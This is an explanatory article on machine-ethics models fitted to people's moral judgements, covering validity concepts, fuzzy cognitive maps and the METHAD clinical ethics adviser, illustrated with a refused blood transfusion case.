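# Machine-ethics systems fitted to human moral judgements, and whether they are valid

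## What it means to fit a moral model to people's judgements

In machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, researchers try to build machines that act or give advice in morally acceptable ways. Some write moral rules directly into a program. Others collect cases, ask people what should happen in each, and have a computer adjust the settings of a mathematical model until its answers come close to people's answers. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, calls the first approach top-down and the second bottom-up. Many designs combine the two, taking a list of considerations from an ethical theory and using the cases to set how much each one counts.

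Researchers have fitted models in this way to ethicists' verdicts on hospital cases, online votes about self-driving cars and survey answers about who should receive a kidney. Anyone can measure how closely these models agree with people, but it is harder to say whether that agreement makes them valid, partly because "valid" has several meanings here.

### From a patient to a row of numbers

A woman is bleeding heavily after an operation. A blood transfusion would almost certainly save her life and carries little risk, but she is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses it. She is an adult and understands that she will probably die without the blood. Should the doctors transfuse her against her will? Medical textbooks often use refusals like this as an example. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) says that most ethicists think such a decision must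 stand even if the patient will certainly die.

Someone has to code the story as numbers before a numerical model can use it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the woman's capacity to decide might be 1, the expected gain in years of life 0.9, the chance of that gain 0.95, the risk of harm 0.1 and her wish for the treatment 0. (These values are invented. Real designs use more values. METHAD, a medical-ethics adviser fitted to ethicists' answers, takes up to twenty.) The case also has a label, which is the human answer to it. Here the label is 0, on a scale where 0 means strong opposition to the intervention and 1 means strong support.

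The choice of columns has a history in moral philosophy. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher, argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, helping others and not harming them. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning that it binds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Ross did not fully rank the duties, so a person facing a conflict has to judge which one weighs more in that case.

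Tom Beauchamp and James Childress based principlism, their approach to medical ethics, on considerations of this type in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Its four principles are beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare), non-maleficence (not harming her), respect for autonomy (protecting her right to make informed decisions about her own body) and justice (distributing health care fairly). For the bleeding woman, beneficence favours the transfusion, but respect for autonomy forbids it. Non-maleficence adds little because the risk is small, and justice hardly matters unless blood is scarce.

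Principlism is convenient for designers. Meier and colleagues chose it because it offers the same decision factors across many types of case, and because those factors translate into machine-readable values. Designers also don't have to settle first whether consequences or duties are the foundation of morality. These are good engineering reasons, but they are not evidence that the principles are correct or complete. Some critics find the principles too abstract to guide action. Beauchamp and Childress answer, in a passage quoted by the bioethics news site BioEdge (2025), that "specification and balancing" connect the broad principles to concrete judgements. In a fitted system, choosing the columns takes the place of specification, and the weights determine how the principles are balanced.

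### Choosing the weights

A weight is a number inside the model that sets how strongly one factor affects another. Write xᵢ for the row of numbers that describes case i, yᵢ for its label, and f(xᵢ; w) for the model's output when its weights are w. Fitting, in its standard form, means choosing the w that makes this sum as small as possible:

E(w) = Σᵢ ( f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ )²

Squaring the gaps keeps overshoots and undershoots from cancelling and makes large misses count disproportionately. An output of 0.7 for the transfusion case, against a label of 0, adds 0.49 to the sum, while an output of 0.1 adds only 0.01. Computer scientists call this procedure supervised learning because every training case comes with an answer. Systems differ in how they measure the gap and search for the weights, but the basic procedure is the same.

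A model with two factors can illustrate the procedure. The factors are the medical benefit b and the patient's wish for the treatment p, the output is w_b × b + w_p × p, and we assume that every patient is competent. The training set holds two cases: a beneficial treatment that the patient wants (label 1) and a useless treatment that the patient refuses (label 0). Any two weights that add up to 1 reproduce both labels. In the transfusion case, where the patient refuses a beneficial treatment, putting all the weight on benefit gives an output of 1, so the doctors should transfuse, while putting it all on the patient's wish gives 0, so they should not. The training cases can't show which model is right, because benefit and wish have the same value in each case.

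The problem also occurs outside toy models. METHAD at first went wrong when competent patients refused treatment, for much the same reason. Its lead developer, Meier (2026), explains in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* that patients in the vast majority of training cases wanted the treatment that would help them.

Now add the transfusion case itself, and a patient who demands a useless treatment. The best weights are then one third each, with these results:

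| Case | Benefit | Wish | Label | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial treatment, patient wants it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Useless treatment, patient refuses it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfusion: beneficial, patient refuses it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Useless treatment, patient demands it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

The squared gaps still sum to one third, the smallest sum any weights can give. Yet if outputs of 0.5 or more count as approval, all four of the model's verdicts match the human labels. The agreement rate, the share of cases where the two match, is therefore 100%, even though three of the four outputs miss their labels by a third of the scale.

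If the collection includes the transfusion case twice instead of once, the best weights become 0.2 for benefit and 0.4 for the patient's wish. The labellers' judgements haven't changed, but the collection contains one more refusal. A fitted weight therefore doesn't directly measure how much importance the labellers attach to a factor, because it also depends on which cases were collected.

When several people label the same row differently, the total squared gap between the output and their labels is smallest when the output equals the average label. If three ethicists answer 0 and one answers 1, fitting pulls the output towards 0.25. It would do the same if all four had mild doubts and answered 0.25, so the output alone does not show whether the ethicists disagreed or were all slightly unsure.

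### Overfitting and held-out cases

A model can reproduce its training labels by relying on the wrong features. Suppose every patient in the collection who refused treatment was over sixty. Fitting may then put the weight on age instead of refusal, and the model would approve a forced transfusion for a woman of thirty. Statisticians call it overfitting when the weights reflect accidents of the sample rather than a pattern that holds in new cases. The risk grows with the number of weights. A model with as many free weights as cases can often match every label exactly, just as a curve with enough bends can pass through any set of points.

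Designers guard against overfitting by keeping some cases out of the fitting and using them only for testing. Overfitting usually shows up as a high agreement rate on the training cases and a much lower one on these held-out cases.

The test is limited because the held-out cases normally come from the same collection as the training cases and have labels from the same people. If the collection contains no young patient who refuses, the test will not reveal the age error. If the labellers share a prejudice, a model scores better on held-out cases by reproducing it. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that models can learn wrong rules and give unreliable answers to cases unlike the training data. A good held-out score does not generally rule out either failure.

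### Where particular people's judgements enter

Human judgement enters a fitted model at three points, and only one of them is the label.

Before fitting a model, its designer decides which factors it contains and which of them can influence which. If the bleeding woman were pregnant and close to term, her refusal would also endanger someone else. Meier holds that protecting a dependent third party may outweigh a patient's autonomy, whereas danger to the patient alone may not. But if the data have no column for third parties, the pregnant and non-pregnant woman have identical rows, and the model must return the same output for both, however well it fits the data. Similarly, if the designer draws no path from the patient's wish to the verdict, her refusal cannot affect the model's verdict in the transfusion case, whatever data the model is fitted to.

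Someone also has to describe each patient in numbers. One doctor might hear the woman explain her faith calmly and enter 1 for capacity, while another suspects that blood loss has clouded her thinking and enters 0.5. Quality of life is even harder to code because, as Meier and colleagues note, outsiders frequently underestimate how good life is for people with disabilities. Coding can also introduce social inequality unintentionally. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses American programs that used the cost of a patient's past care to estimate how much care the patient needed. Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with the same needs, largely because they had less access to care. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black.

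The label is the most visible of the three points. When pathologists label images of tissue, a tumour is either present or absent. Meier and colleagues concede that ethical cases rarely have an objectively correct solution of that kind, but supervised learning still needs a definite answer for each one. Tolmeijer and colleagues list laypeople, experts and the law as possible standards for testing a machine, and identify a problem with each: popular opinion varies between cultures, experts are sometimes deeply divided, and the law does not cover most everyday morality. The wording of the question matters too, because the same ethicist may answer "What should the doctors do?" and "What would an ethics committee advise?" differently, and a label of zero or one does not record which she was asked.

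### Reliability and the senses of validity

A model's rate of agreement with held-out judgements tests how well it predicts. Jacobs and Wallach observe that computer scientists concentrate on predictive tests, while social scientists who measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social status, ask about reliability and validity. Models fitted to moral judgements also raise these questions, along with a further one.

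| Term | Question | In the transfusion case |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Do the same judge, or different judges, give the same answer to the same case? | An ethicist upholds the refusal in March and overrides it in June: her labels are unreliable. |
| Criterion validity | Does the output agree with a chosen outside standard? | The model opposes the transfusion, and so does the hospital's ethics panel. |
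| Construct validity | Does the model measure what it claims to measure? | The score named "respect for autonomy" tracks the woman's informed choice, not how much the blood would help her. |
| External validity | Do the results hold for other cases, judges, places and times? | The model still agrees with local ethicists when the patient is seventeen or the hospital is abroad. |
| Normative validity | Is the verdict morally right or justified? | Withholding the blood is what the doctors ought to do. |

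*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, distinguishes random error, which reduces reliability, from systematic error, which reduces validity. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a respected New York teacher whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. They focus on such changes over time and leave out agreement between judges, which they consider less relevant to quantitative methods. Such agreement is highly relevant to a model fitted to labels, because judges produce the labels it is trained to match. If two ethicists give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on 20% of cases, a model can match only one of them on each of those cases, so its average agreement with the pair cannot exceed 90%.

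The distinction between criterion and construct validity goes back to Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). To check a test against a criterion, an investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of what she wants to predict, and computes the correlation. Construct validity becomes the issue when no available criterion is fully adequate. In their example, an investigator checks a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against psychiatrists' ratings. The psychiatrists also work from a limited sample of behaviour, so their ratings may be no more valid than the test, and a positive correlation indicates only that the test and the ratings reflect some common factor.

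An ethics panel is a criterion of this sort. Where patients want the treatments that help them, a model that tracks only medical benefit will nearly always agree with the panel. Its overall agreement rate would look excellent, even though its "autonomy" score would not measure autonomy. Only cases like the transfusion, where the patient's choice differs from what would benefit them medically, can reveal the mistake.

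Cronbach and Meehl allow that an instrument can become better than the criterion first used to validate it. People first judged heat by touch, and they came to trust the thermometer partly because it agreed with those judgements. It then replaced touch as the standard because observers agreed on its readings, melting points came out nearly constant, and physicists eventually had a theory that explained why mercury expands. A moral model fitted to ethicists' judgements might in principle improve on them, but it would need independent checks of comparable strength, and it is hard to say what those checks would be for a concept such as respect for autonomy.

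"Autonomy" can also be understood in more than one way. Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways, and they ask designers to state which understanding they are measuring. The same problem applies to autonomy. It could mean following the patient's present choice or following her settled convictions, and these conflict if the woman, frightened, asks for the blood she has refused all her life. Data on patients can't settle which meaning is right, because that is a dispute about values. Jacobs and Wallach also treat construct validity as a matter of degree and include in it the consequences of using the measurements. If doctors who had a score stopped asking the woman for her reasons, that would count against the model even if the score were accurate.

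External validity can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a difference in law. In some jurisdictions, the right to consent to certain treatments does not depend on being a legal adult, and Meier and colleagues say that the age variable would have to be removed from their model before it was used there. Psychologists' terms for validity do not cover normative validity, which concerns whether the judgements are morally right. People can all agree on a verdict and be wrong, as Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate with the once widespread acceptance of slavery.

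## How a fuzzy cognitive map reaches a verdict and learns its weights

METHAD's model is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of named concepts with positive and negative links between them. The idea comes from political science, where *Structure of Decision* (1976), edited by Robert Axelrod, mapped what political leaders believed about causes and effects. An arrow with a plus sign meant that more of one thing would bring more of another, and a minus sign meant that it would bring less. When a plus and a minus arrow lead to the same concept, the signs alone don't show which influence is stronger.

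Bart Kosko, an electrical engineer, added degrees in 1986. As IEEE's *Fuzzy cognitive maps* explains, each link in his version has a weight between −1 and 1. "Fuzzy" refers to these degrees: a concept can be partly active, and one concept can influence another weakly or strongly. The maps can also contain feedback, which Osoba and Kosko (2019), in *Beyond DAGs*, treat as a central feature. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal diagram in which no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.)

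### The update rule

Each concept has an activation, usually between 0 and 1. At every step, the program takes the activations of all the concepts that feed a given concept, multiplies each by the weight of its link, adds up the products and passes the sum through an S-shaped function:

Aᵢ(t+1) = f( Σⱼ wⱼᵢ Aⱼ(t) ), where f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λx))

Aⱼ(t) is the activation of concept j at step t, and wⱼᵢ is the weight of the link from j to i. The function turns any sum into a value between 0 and 1. Its steepness, λ (lambda), determines how quickly that value moves towards 0 or 1 as the sum moves away from zero.

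A sum of zero gives exactly 0.5, whatever the steepness, so a concept that receives no input has the value 0.5 rather than 0. This would erase the information about the patient. For example, no other concept influences whether she has refused treatment, so after one step the value for refusal would be 0.5 whether or not she had refused. The example below avoids this by keeping the inputs fixed at the values the user entered.

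### A refused transfusion, step by step

The case of the bleeding Jehovah's Witness needs only four concepts: benefit, refusal, autonomy and recommendation. Benefit raises the recommendation with a weight of 0.6. Refusal raises autonomy with a weight of 1.0, and autonomy lowers the recommendation with a weight of −1.0. The steepness is 5. Benefit and refusal stay at 1, while autonomy and recommendation start at 0.

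| Step | Benefit | Refusal | Autonomy | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

At step 1, autonomy is still 0 when the program calculates the recommendation, so only benefit affects it, and the output is f(0.6) = 0.95. At step 2, the program includes the autonomy value of 0.99, so the sum is 0.6 − 0.99 = −0.39 and the output is f(−0.39) = 0.12. The values stay the same after that. If outputs of 0.5 or more count as approval, the recommendation changes from approving the transfusion at step 1 to opposing it at step 2.

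METHAD's output follows a similar course when a competent patient refuses life-saving treatment. Meier and colleagues describe an initial spike that reflects the medical benefit, then a reversal once the refusal takes effect. In the small map, the spike occurs because benefit reaches the recommendation through one link and refusal through two, so refusal takes effect a step later. The arrangement of the links produces this sequence, although it resembles a person weighing one consideration and then another.

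If the same patient had not refused, autonomy would receive no input and its value would be 0.5. The recommendation would settle at f(0.6 − 0.5) = 0.62. A highly beneficial treatment that nobody opposes therefore gets only lukewarm support, because half of the autonomy effect is present even without a refusal.

### Steepness, cycles and rival update rules

The steepness strongly affects how decisive the output looks. With a steepness of 1 instead of 5, the same weights give the same verdicts, but the outputs are much closer together, at 0.47 for the refused transfusion and 0.52 for the unrefused one. An output of 0.12 therefore has no fixed meaning as a probability or a degree of conviction, because it depends partly on a setting that has nothing to do with ethics.

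A map settles when its activations stop changing. If the inputs are fixed and there are no loops, it always settles, in at most as many steps as there are links in the longest chain. Loops can prevent this. For example, suppose two concepts each lower the other with a weight of −1 and both start at 0. With a steepness of 5, their activations swing up and down by shrinking amounts until both reach about 0.24. With a steepness of 10, they alternate indefinitely between about 0.48 and 0.01.

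*FCMpy*, a software package for building these maps (Mkhitaryan, Giabbanelli and colleagues, 2021), stops the simulation when the change between two steps falls below a threshold or after a maximum number of steps. If a map is cycling, the answer is whichever point of the cycle the simulation has reached at that maximum.

The package also offers two variants of the update rule. The first adds a concept's own previous activation to the sum. The second does the same after rescaling all activations so that 0.5 counts as zero. With the weights and starting values of the transfusion example, the first variant settles at 0.94, in favour of treating the patient against her will, because the recommendation's activation rises sharply early on and is then added back into its own sum at each step. The second ends close to 0. Nobody can therefore tell what a set of weights implies without knowing the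 update rule. The difference doesn't show that one rule is morally better than another, since fitting would normally find different weights for each.

### When the cases leave a weight undetermined

Suppose now that the weight from refusal to autonomy is 0.05 instead of 1.0, with everything else as in the original example.

| Case | Output with weight 1.0 | Output with weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
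| No refusal, benefit 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| No refusal, benefit 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| No refusal, benefit 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Refusal, benefit 1 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The two maps agree on every case without a refusal, because the weight is multiplied by a refusal value of 0. They disagree on the transfusion, where the map with the lower weight favours treatment. As with the earlier two-factor model, if no patient in the training set refuses, fitting cannot distinguish the maps, and neither can testing on held-out cases from the same collection.

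The signs of the weights do not show the fault, because in both maps refusal raises autonomy and autonomy lowers the recommendation, as an ethicist would expect.

A general version of this problem follows from the mathematics in Feng, Lu and colleagues' *The Learning of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps With Noisy Data* (2019). They undo the S-shaped function, which turns each observation of a concept into a linear equation whose unknowns are the incoming weights. If an input is 0 in every observation, its weight is multiplied by 0 in every equation and can take any value. Recording consent as 1 and refusal as 0 doesn't solve the problem, because consent would then be 1 in every training case and the data still wouldn't show what happens when it is absent.

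These equations also require a recorded activation for every concept at every step. Sensors may provide this for a physical system, but an ethical case normally provides only the inputs and one label for the final recommendation. No ethicist reports a value for "autonomy" at step 1. The cases therefore constrain the weights into and out of the middle concepts only indirectly.

A demonstration by Mkhitaryan and colleagues shows how far a well-fitting map can be from the one that produced the data. They simulated a water tank using a map of five concepts and eight links, then had a genetic algorithm reconstruct the weights from three successive states. The two steps between those states give ten equations, one per concept for each step, but the algorithm had to set 25 weights, including links from concepts to themselves. Its map reached a fitness score of 0.979, where 1 is a perfect match.

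Yet all 25 weights in the reconstructed map differ from zero, including a weight of −0.83 between the second and fourth concepts, which have no direct link in the original. The reconstructed map's error was about seven times as large on new starting states as on the data used to fit it.

One refusal in the training set can in principle separate the two transfusion maps, but in practice its influence may be small. Suppose the set has 50 cases, including one refused transfusion labelled 0, and both maps reproduce the other 49 labels exactly. The mean squared gap is 0.0003 for the map with a weight of 1.0 and 0.006 for the other. A search that stops once the mean falls below 0.01 could accept either map. METHAD's developers dealt with its early error on refusals by adding cases in which autonomy decided the outcome.

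### Merging experts' ratings

Designers can also ask experts how strongly one concept affects another, rather than fitting the weights. Experts usually answer in words such as "medium" or "very high", which the designers convert into numbers. Mkhitaryan and colleagues describe a common four-step procedure.

The program first represents each word as a triangle over a range of numbers. "High", for example, begins at 0.5, peaks at 0.75 and ends at 1, while "very high" begins at 0.75 and peaks at 1. The program limits the height of each triangle to the share of experts who chose that word. It then overlays the triangles, keeping the highest line at every point. The weight is the horizontal position of the resulting shape's centre of gravity.

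In their example, about half of the experts choose "high", a third "very high" and a sixth "medium". If "medium" runs from 0.25 to 0.75, the merged weight is about 0.70. Averaging the three peaks, weighted by the number of experts, would give 0.79, so the merging procedure itself lowers the weight.

A merged weight also hides disagreement among the experts. Mkhitaryan and colleagues measure this separately with entropy, a statistic that is 0 when all experts choose the same word and rises as their answers spread out. In this example, the entropy is about 1.46. Their software can also list the links that some experts rated positive and others negative, which is a more serious conflict than one between "high" and "very high".

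These experts judge general relationships, such as how much a refusal should count, whereas the people who label cases judge individual patients. The two kinds of judgement can conflict. An ethicist may rate autonomy "very high" in the abstract and still override it in a particular case, or may consistently uphold refusals without being able to put a number on autonomy. A map made from ratings must therefore be tested against verdicts on cases before anyone can claim that it agrees with ethicists about what to do.

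### Hebbian learning

Feng and colleagues divide the methods for learning weights from data into Hebbian methods, population-based methods and hybrids of the two. Hebbian learning is named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that the connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when they are active together. In the simplest version, the program increases each weight by a small amount proportional to the product of the activations of the two concepts it links. Practical versions also let weights decay so they don't grow without limit.

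The program usually starts from the experts' weights and adjusts them while the map is running, until selected outputs are stable and lie within a range chosen by the user. In the water-tank example, one variant took 63 steps and kept the eight original links, but halved the weight of one from −0.40 to −0.20. Another finished in 19 steps but added new links. Mkhitaryan and colleagues warn that these methods mostly work only with particular combinations of settings, including the learning rate and the steepness.

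Hebbian learning suits a machine that should keep a water level within certain limits, but it is less suitable for reproducing moral judgements because the basic method never compares the output for each case with that case's label. If benefit and recommendation are often high together, the method strengthens the link between them, even if the ethicists rejected some of those treatments.

### A genetic algorithm

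METHAD's developers used a genetic algorithm, the best-known population-based method. It treats a complete set of weights as one candidate, creates many candidates and repeatedly recombines the better ones. Stach's *Learning and aggregation of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2010) recommends this kind of search because it works well when the range of possible weights is large and continuous.

For example, the four-concept map could be trained on three cases: a beneficial treatment without a refusal (label 1), the same treatment with a refusal (label 0) and a useless treatment without a refusal (label 0).

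1. **Population.** The program fills a pool with random candidates. Each candidate for this map consists of three weights between −1 and 1. Mkhitaryan and colleagues use a pool of 100 in their demonstration.
2. **Error score.** It runs every candidate on all the training cases and measures how far the outputs are from the labels. A smaller error means a higher fitness.
3. **Selection.** It picks parents, giving fitter candidates a better chance. In a tournament, for example, it draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best of them.
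4. **Crossover.** It cuts two parents' lists of weights at the same point and swaps the parts, which produces two children.
5. **Mutation.** It changes a few weights at random, so that the search can reach values that neither parent had.
6. **Replacement and stopping.** The children replace some or all of the old pool, and the cycle starts again. It ends when a candidate is good enough, when progress has stalled or when the program reaches a set number of rounds.

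The table shows one successful line of descent. Parent A ignores refusals, while parent B gives too little weight to benefit. The child takes its first weight from A and the other two from B.

| Candidate | Benefit to recommendation | Refusal to autonomy | Autonomy to recommendation | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.84 |
| Parent B | 0.1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.78 |
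| Child | 0.9 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.17 |
| Child after mutation | 0.7 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.11 |

Most crossovers and mutations are less successful. The other child of these parents, with weights of 0.1, 0 and −0.9, has an error of 0.76 and would probably soon disappear from the pool.

The algorithm needs only a score for each candidate set of weights, not an equation for improving them, so it can work with labels for the final recommendation alone. It isn't guaranteed to find the best weights, and two runs can end with different ones because chance affects almost every stage. It is also slow on large maps. Feng and colleagues point out that the number of possible weights grows with the square of the number of concepts, and they consider population-based methods very slow for maps with hundreds of concepts.

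The method's record in engineering doesn't directly show how well it will work in ethics. In *Genetic learning of fuzzy cognitive maps*, Stach, Kurgan and colleagues (2005) tested it on 200 maps and needed only one sequence of states for each, but that sequence contained a value for every concept at every step. An ethics case with a single label provides much less information, so the search can more easily find weights that fit for the wrong reasons.

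### Ethical systems that do without fitted verdicts

Some fuzzy systems for ethics do not use people's verdicts on a collection of cases. Omari and Mohammadian (2016), in *Rule based fuzzy cognitive maps and natural language processing in machine ethics*, built a map of medical-ethics principles and derived its link strengths from texts. Their program measured how similar the wording of each principle's description was to that of a case description, using word patterns learned from Wikipedia.

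The case concerned a man with liver cancer who wanted a transplant, which offered a 5–15% chance of surviving one year without cancer. Two physicians had decided not to put him on the list. The similarity scores seemed right for some principles but conflicted with human assessments of beneficence and justice, which the authors considered central to the dilemma. This is not very surprising, because a case report can discuss a principle at length even if that principle isn't decisive. METHAD, published six years later, derived its weights from ethicists' verdicts instead of textual similarity.

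More recent work often uses hand-written fuzzy rules instead of a map. In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) consider a care robot whose competent adult patient refuses her medicine. Experts wrote rules that infer the risk of harm from the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition. The robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium and tries again immediately if it is high. Each rule has a hand-set certainty factor that limits how strongly its conclusion holds.

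Dyoub and Lisi compared their model with a reference version developed with domain experts and found that their model omitted the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. After they added these, the model passed one of two numerical checks, scoring 0.72 where the experts required more than 0.70, and failed the other with 0.64. The checks test criterion validity on a very small scale.

The model's construct validity is more doubtful. Dyoub and Lisi name respect for autonomy as one of the duties at stake, but no input represents it. If a clear-headed patient with a severe illness refuses her medicine, the robot will ask her again later, whatever her reasons. Her autonomy is protected only in that the robot cannot force her to take it.

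Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, wrote rules for a robot that someone asks to open the curtains. The robot should open them if the person is dressed. If the person is undressed, it should leave them closed unless the person is highly distressed. A program estimates distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, each divided into three levels. In the worked example, the person is undressed but the score is 0.635, above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains. At 0.59, it would have left them closed to protect the person's privacy.

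Assadi and Inverardi explain the threshold by where the "medium" and "high" ranges of distress overlap. That is a fact about their curves, but it isn't evidence that people, or ethicists, think privacy should give way at that point. Fitting the threshold to people's verdicts would at least tie it to someone's moral judgement. But a designer who thinks of a rare situation, such as a competent refusal, can write a rule for it even if no training case contains it.

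Assadi and Inverardi conclude from their survey that fully implemented and validated fuzzy systems for ethical decisions "remain unexplored". The survey does not include METHAD, which its developers implemented and tested on held-out cases. However, METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map rather than a list of fuzzy rules.

### How much can one read from learned weights?

Meier and colleagues chose a fuzzy cognitive map partly because people can inspect it. Every concept has a name, and METHAD's map has only 21 concepts and 54 links. They say one can check whether the signs and strengths of the learned weights match what ethicists suggest. In an ordinary neural network, the units in the middle have no names, and there may be millions of connections.

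This is an advantage, because a negative link from decision-making capacity to autonomy would be easy to spot, and the ethicists on the team could tell the programmers which concepts to include and connect. A link's strength is harder to assess than its sign. In the transfusion map, the verdict changes when the weight from refusal to autonomy crosses about 0.08. A weight of 0.10 gives an output of 0.47, against treatment, while 0.05 gives 0.55, in favour of it. An ethicist may find both weights suspiciously low, but she couldn't tell by looking that only one produces the verdict she wants, because that depends on the steepness, the update rule and every other weight on the way to the recommendation.

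The concepts' names may also be misleading, because designers choose them before fitting, and fitting takes no account of what they mean. If two middle concepts have the same permitted links, swapping all their weights leaves every output unchanged, so the training labels cannot determine which is "autonomy" and which is "beneficence". Designers can prevent this by giving each concept different inputs, as METHAD's developers did when they grouped the questions by principle. Even then, a concept's role may not suit its name. In the transfusion map, "autonomy" works only as an objection to treatment, so a patient who competently asks for the transfusion would gain no support from it.

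A more reliable check is to change one input and watch the output. Adding a refusal of the beneficial treatment lowers the recommendation from 0.62 to 0.12 in the original map, but only to 0.55 in the map with the weaker link. An ethicist can recognise the second result as wrong without having a view on what the weight should be. The same check works on a neural network without named concepts, so it doesn't depend on the transparency for which Meier and colleagues chose the map.

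## METHAD: a clinical ethics adviser fitted to ethicists' answers

When doctors, patients and relatives cannot agree on a treatment, a hospital can refer the case to its clinical ethics committee. METHAD (Medical Ethics Advisor) is a program that tries to give the answer such a committee would give. Lukas Meier, Alice Hein, Klaus Diepold and Alena Buyx, of the Technical University of Munich, published it in 2022. Meier calls the committees' work highly important but labour-intensive, and notes that their answers sometimes take a long time. In the technical companion to the main article, *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (2022), Hein, Meier and colleagues write that the model approximates their ethicists' answers "fairly well".

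An earlier program by Anderson, Anderson and Armen dealt mainly with competent patients who refuse beneficial treatment. The Munich team wanted to cover many more dilemmas, but METHAD can still only be used to decide whether doctors should start, continue or withdraw a particular treatment. It cannot help a nurse decide whether to tell a patient's brother about an inherited disease, because that decision is not about treatment.

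### What the program asks

In one of the team's example cases, a ten-year-old has leukaemia. Chemotherapy is highly effective and the child's prognosis is very promising, but the side effects are severe and the parents want to stop all treatment. A doctor who took this case to METHAD would answer up to twenty questions, most of them grouped under three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles.

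The first questions cover the child's present health and what would happen without the treatment. This background is needed because the same gain, such as an extra month of life, may be a marginal improvement for one patient and an extremely good outcome for another. For beneficence, the doctor enters how much the treatment would lengthen the child's life or improve its quality, and how likely each effect is. The questions on non-maleficence cover how much the treatment might shorten the child's life or make it worse, how likely that is, and how willing the patient is to take the risk. Some treatments, such as dialysis, prolong life but make it less pleasant, so the patient can also mark on a slider whether length or quality matters more.

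The questions on autonomy are used to establish whose wishes count. Doctors usually judge a patient either capable of deciding or not. METHAD adds two levels in between, because people who lack full capacity can often still express preferences. The team regards these levels as experimental. If capacity is impaired, further questions cover any advance directive (a document setting out what treatment a person would want) and how well it fits the present decision. They also cover any surrogate, usually a close relative, and how well that person knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows what the patient would want, METHAD is supposed to rely on the expected benefits and harms alone.

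Law and professional guidelines set this order of precedence, but the team did not program it as a rule. Meier and colleagues expected the map to learn from the cases to give more weight to a directive that fits the situation than to a vague one, and more to a well-informed surrogate than to a badly informed one. The published scores cover whole types of case, so it is hard to tell from them whether the map learned this. In the leukaemia case, at least, METHAD recommended continuing the chemotherapy against the parents' wishes, as the ethicists did.

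The twenty answers are the inputs to the map, which has 21 concepts and 54 links. The 21 concepts also include the principles and the recommendation, so some answers must share a concept.

### Why the map leaves out justice

The fourth principle, justice, requires a fair distribution of health care but does not define fairness. Libertarians emphasise individual choice, communitarians the welfare of the group, egalitarians equal access and utilitarians the greatest total well-being. Health systems reflect these differences. Britain's National Health Service treats everyone and allocates resources largely by quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life. Americans have traditionally been expected to protect their health on their own initiative. Countries' rules for allocating intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic varied widely. Meier and colleagues add that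 even people who agreed on a theory could calculate fairness in many ways. They did not want to build one definition of fairness into a pilot study, so METHAD considers only the individual patient, and the user has to decide whether a treatment costs too much.

Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, call leaving justice out of METHAD a missed opportunity, and they regard any such algorithm that omits it as unethical. In their view, social and economic conditions are connected to all the other factors in a medical decision. They point to unequal access to critical care and vaccines during the pandemic, and METHAD would operate within the same health-care system. Suppose two patients have the same disease, but one reached hospital late because she had no insurance and is now expected to benefit less from treatment. The doctor enters the smaller expected benefit as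 a medical fact, and METHAD may then give weaker support for treating her.

Leaving out justice is therefore not neutral. But adding a justice score to METHAD would not have solved the problem, because the cases came from collections meant to even out national differences. A fitted weight for justice might have averaged incompatible theories, and no hospital could have known which theory it was applying. With justice left out, users can at least see that METHAD does not settle the question.

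Considerations of justice may have entered through the labels anyway. If a committee turned down a treatment partly because of its cost, the case is labelled 0 but has no value for cost. Fitting then attributes the verdict to something else, such as a low expected benefit. Meier and colleagues discuss this general danger as omitted-variable bias. Their example is a program without a question about loss of quality of life, which would recommend excruciating treatments whenever the gain in life expectancy was large enough.

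### Where the labels came from

The team considered three sources of labels: court judgments, surveys of the public and decisions by clinical ethics committees. They rejected court judgments because courts rely on several factors that are irrelevant to medical ethics, and because what is legal is not always ethical. METHAD's questions on capacity, directives and surrogates still follow legal standards.

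METHAD's developers rejected surveys because a decision about a real patient depends on more detail than a broad survey could convey. But METHAD doesn't receive all that detail either, which weakens the argument. It receives at most twenty answers, and a survey could present the same twenty. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, agree that a mass survey on full-length clinical cases wouldn't be feasible, but suggest that a model could learn from very large numbers of ordinary judgements about short, simple cases. It might then pick up how people respond to intentions, harms, benefits and fairness, and apply those patterns to longer cases.

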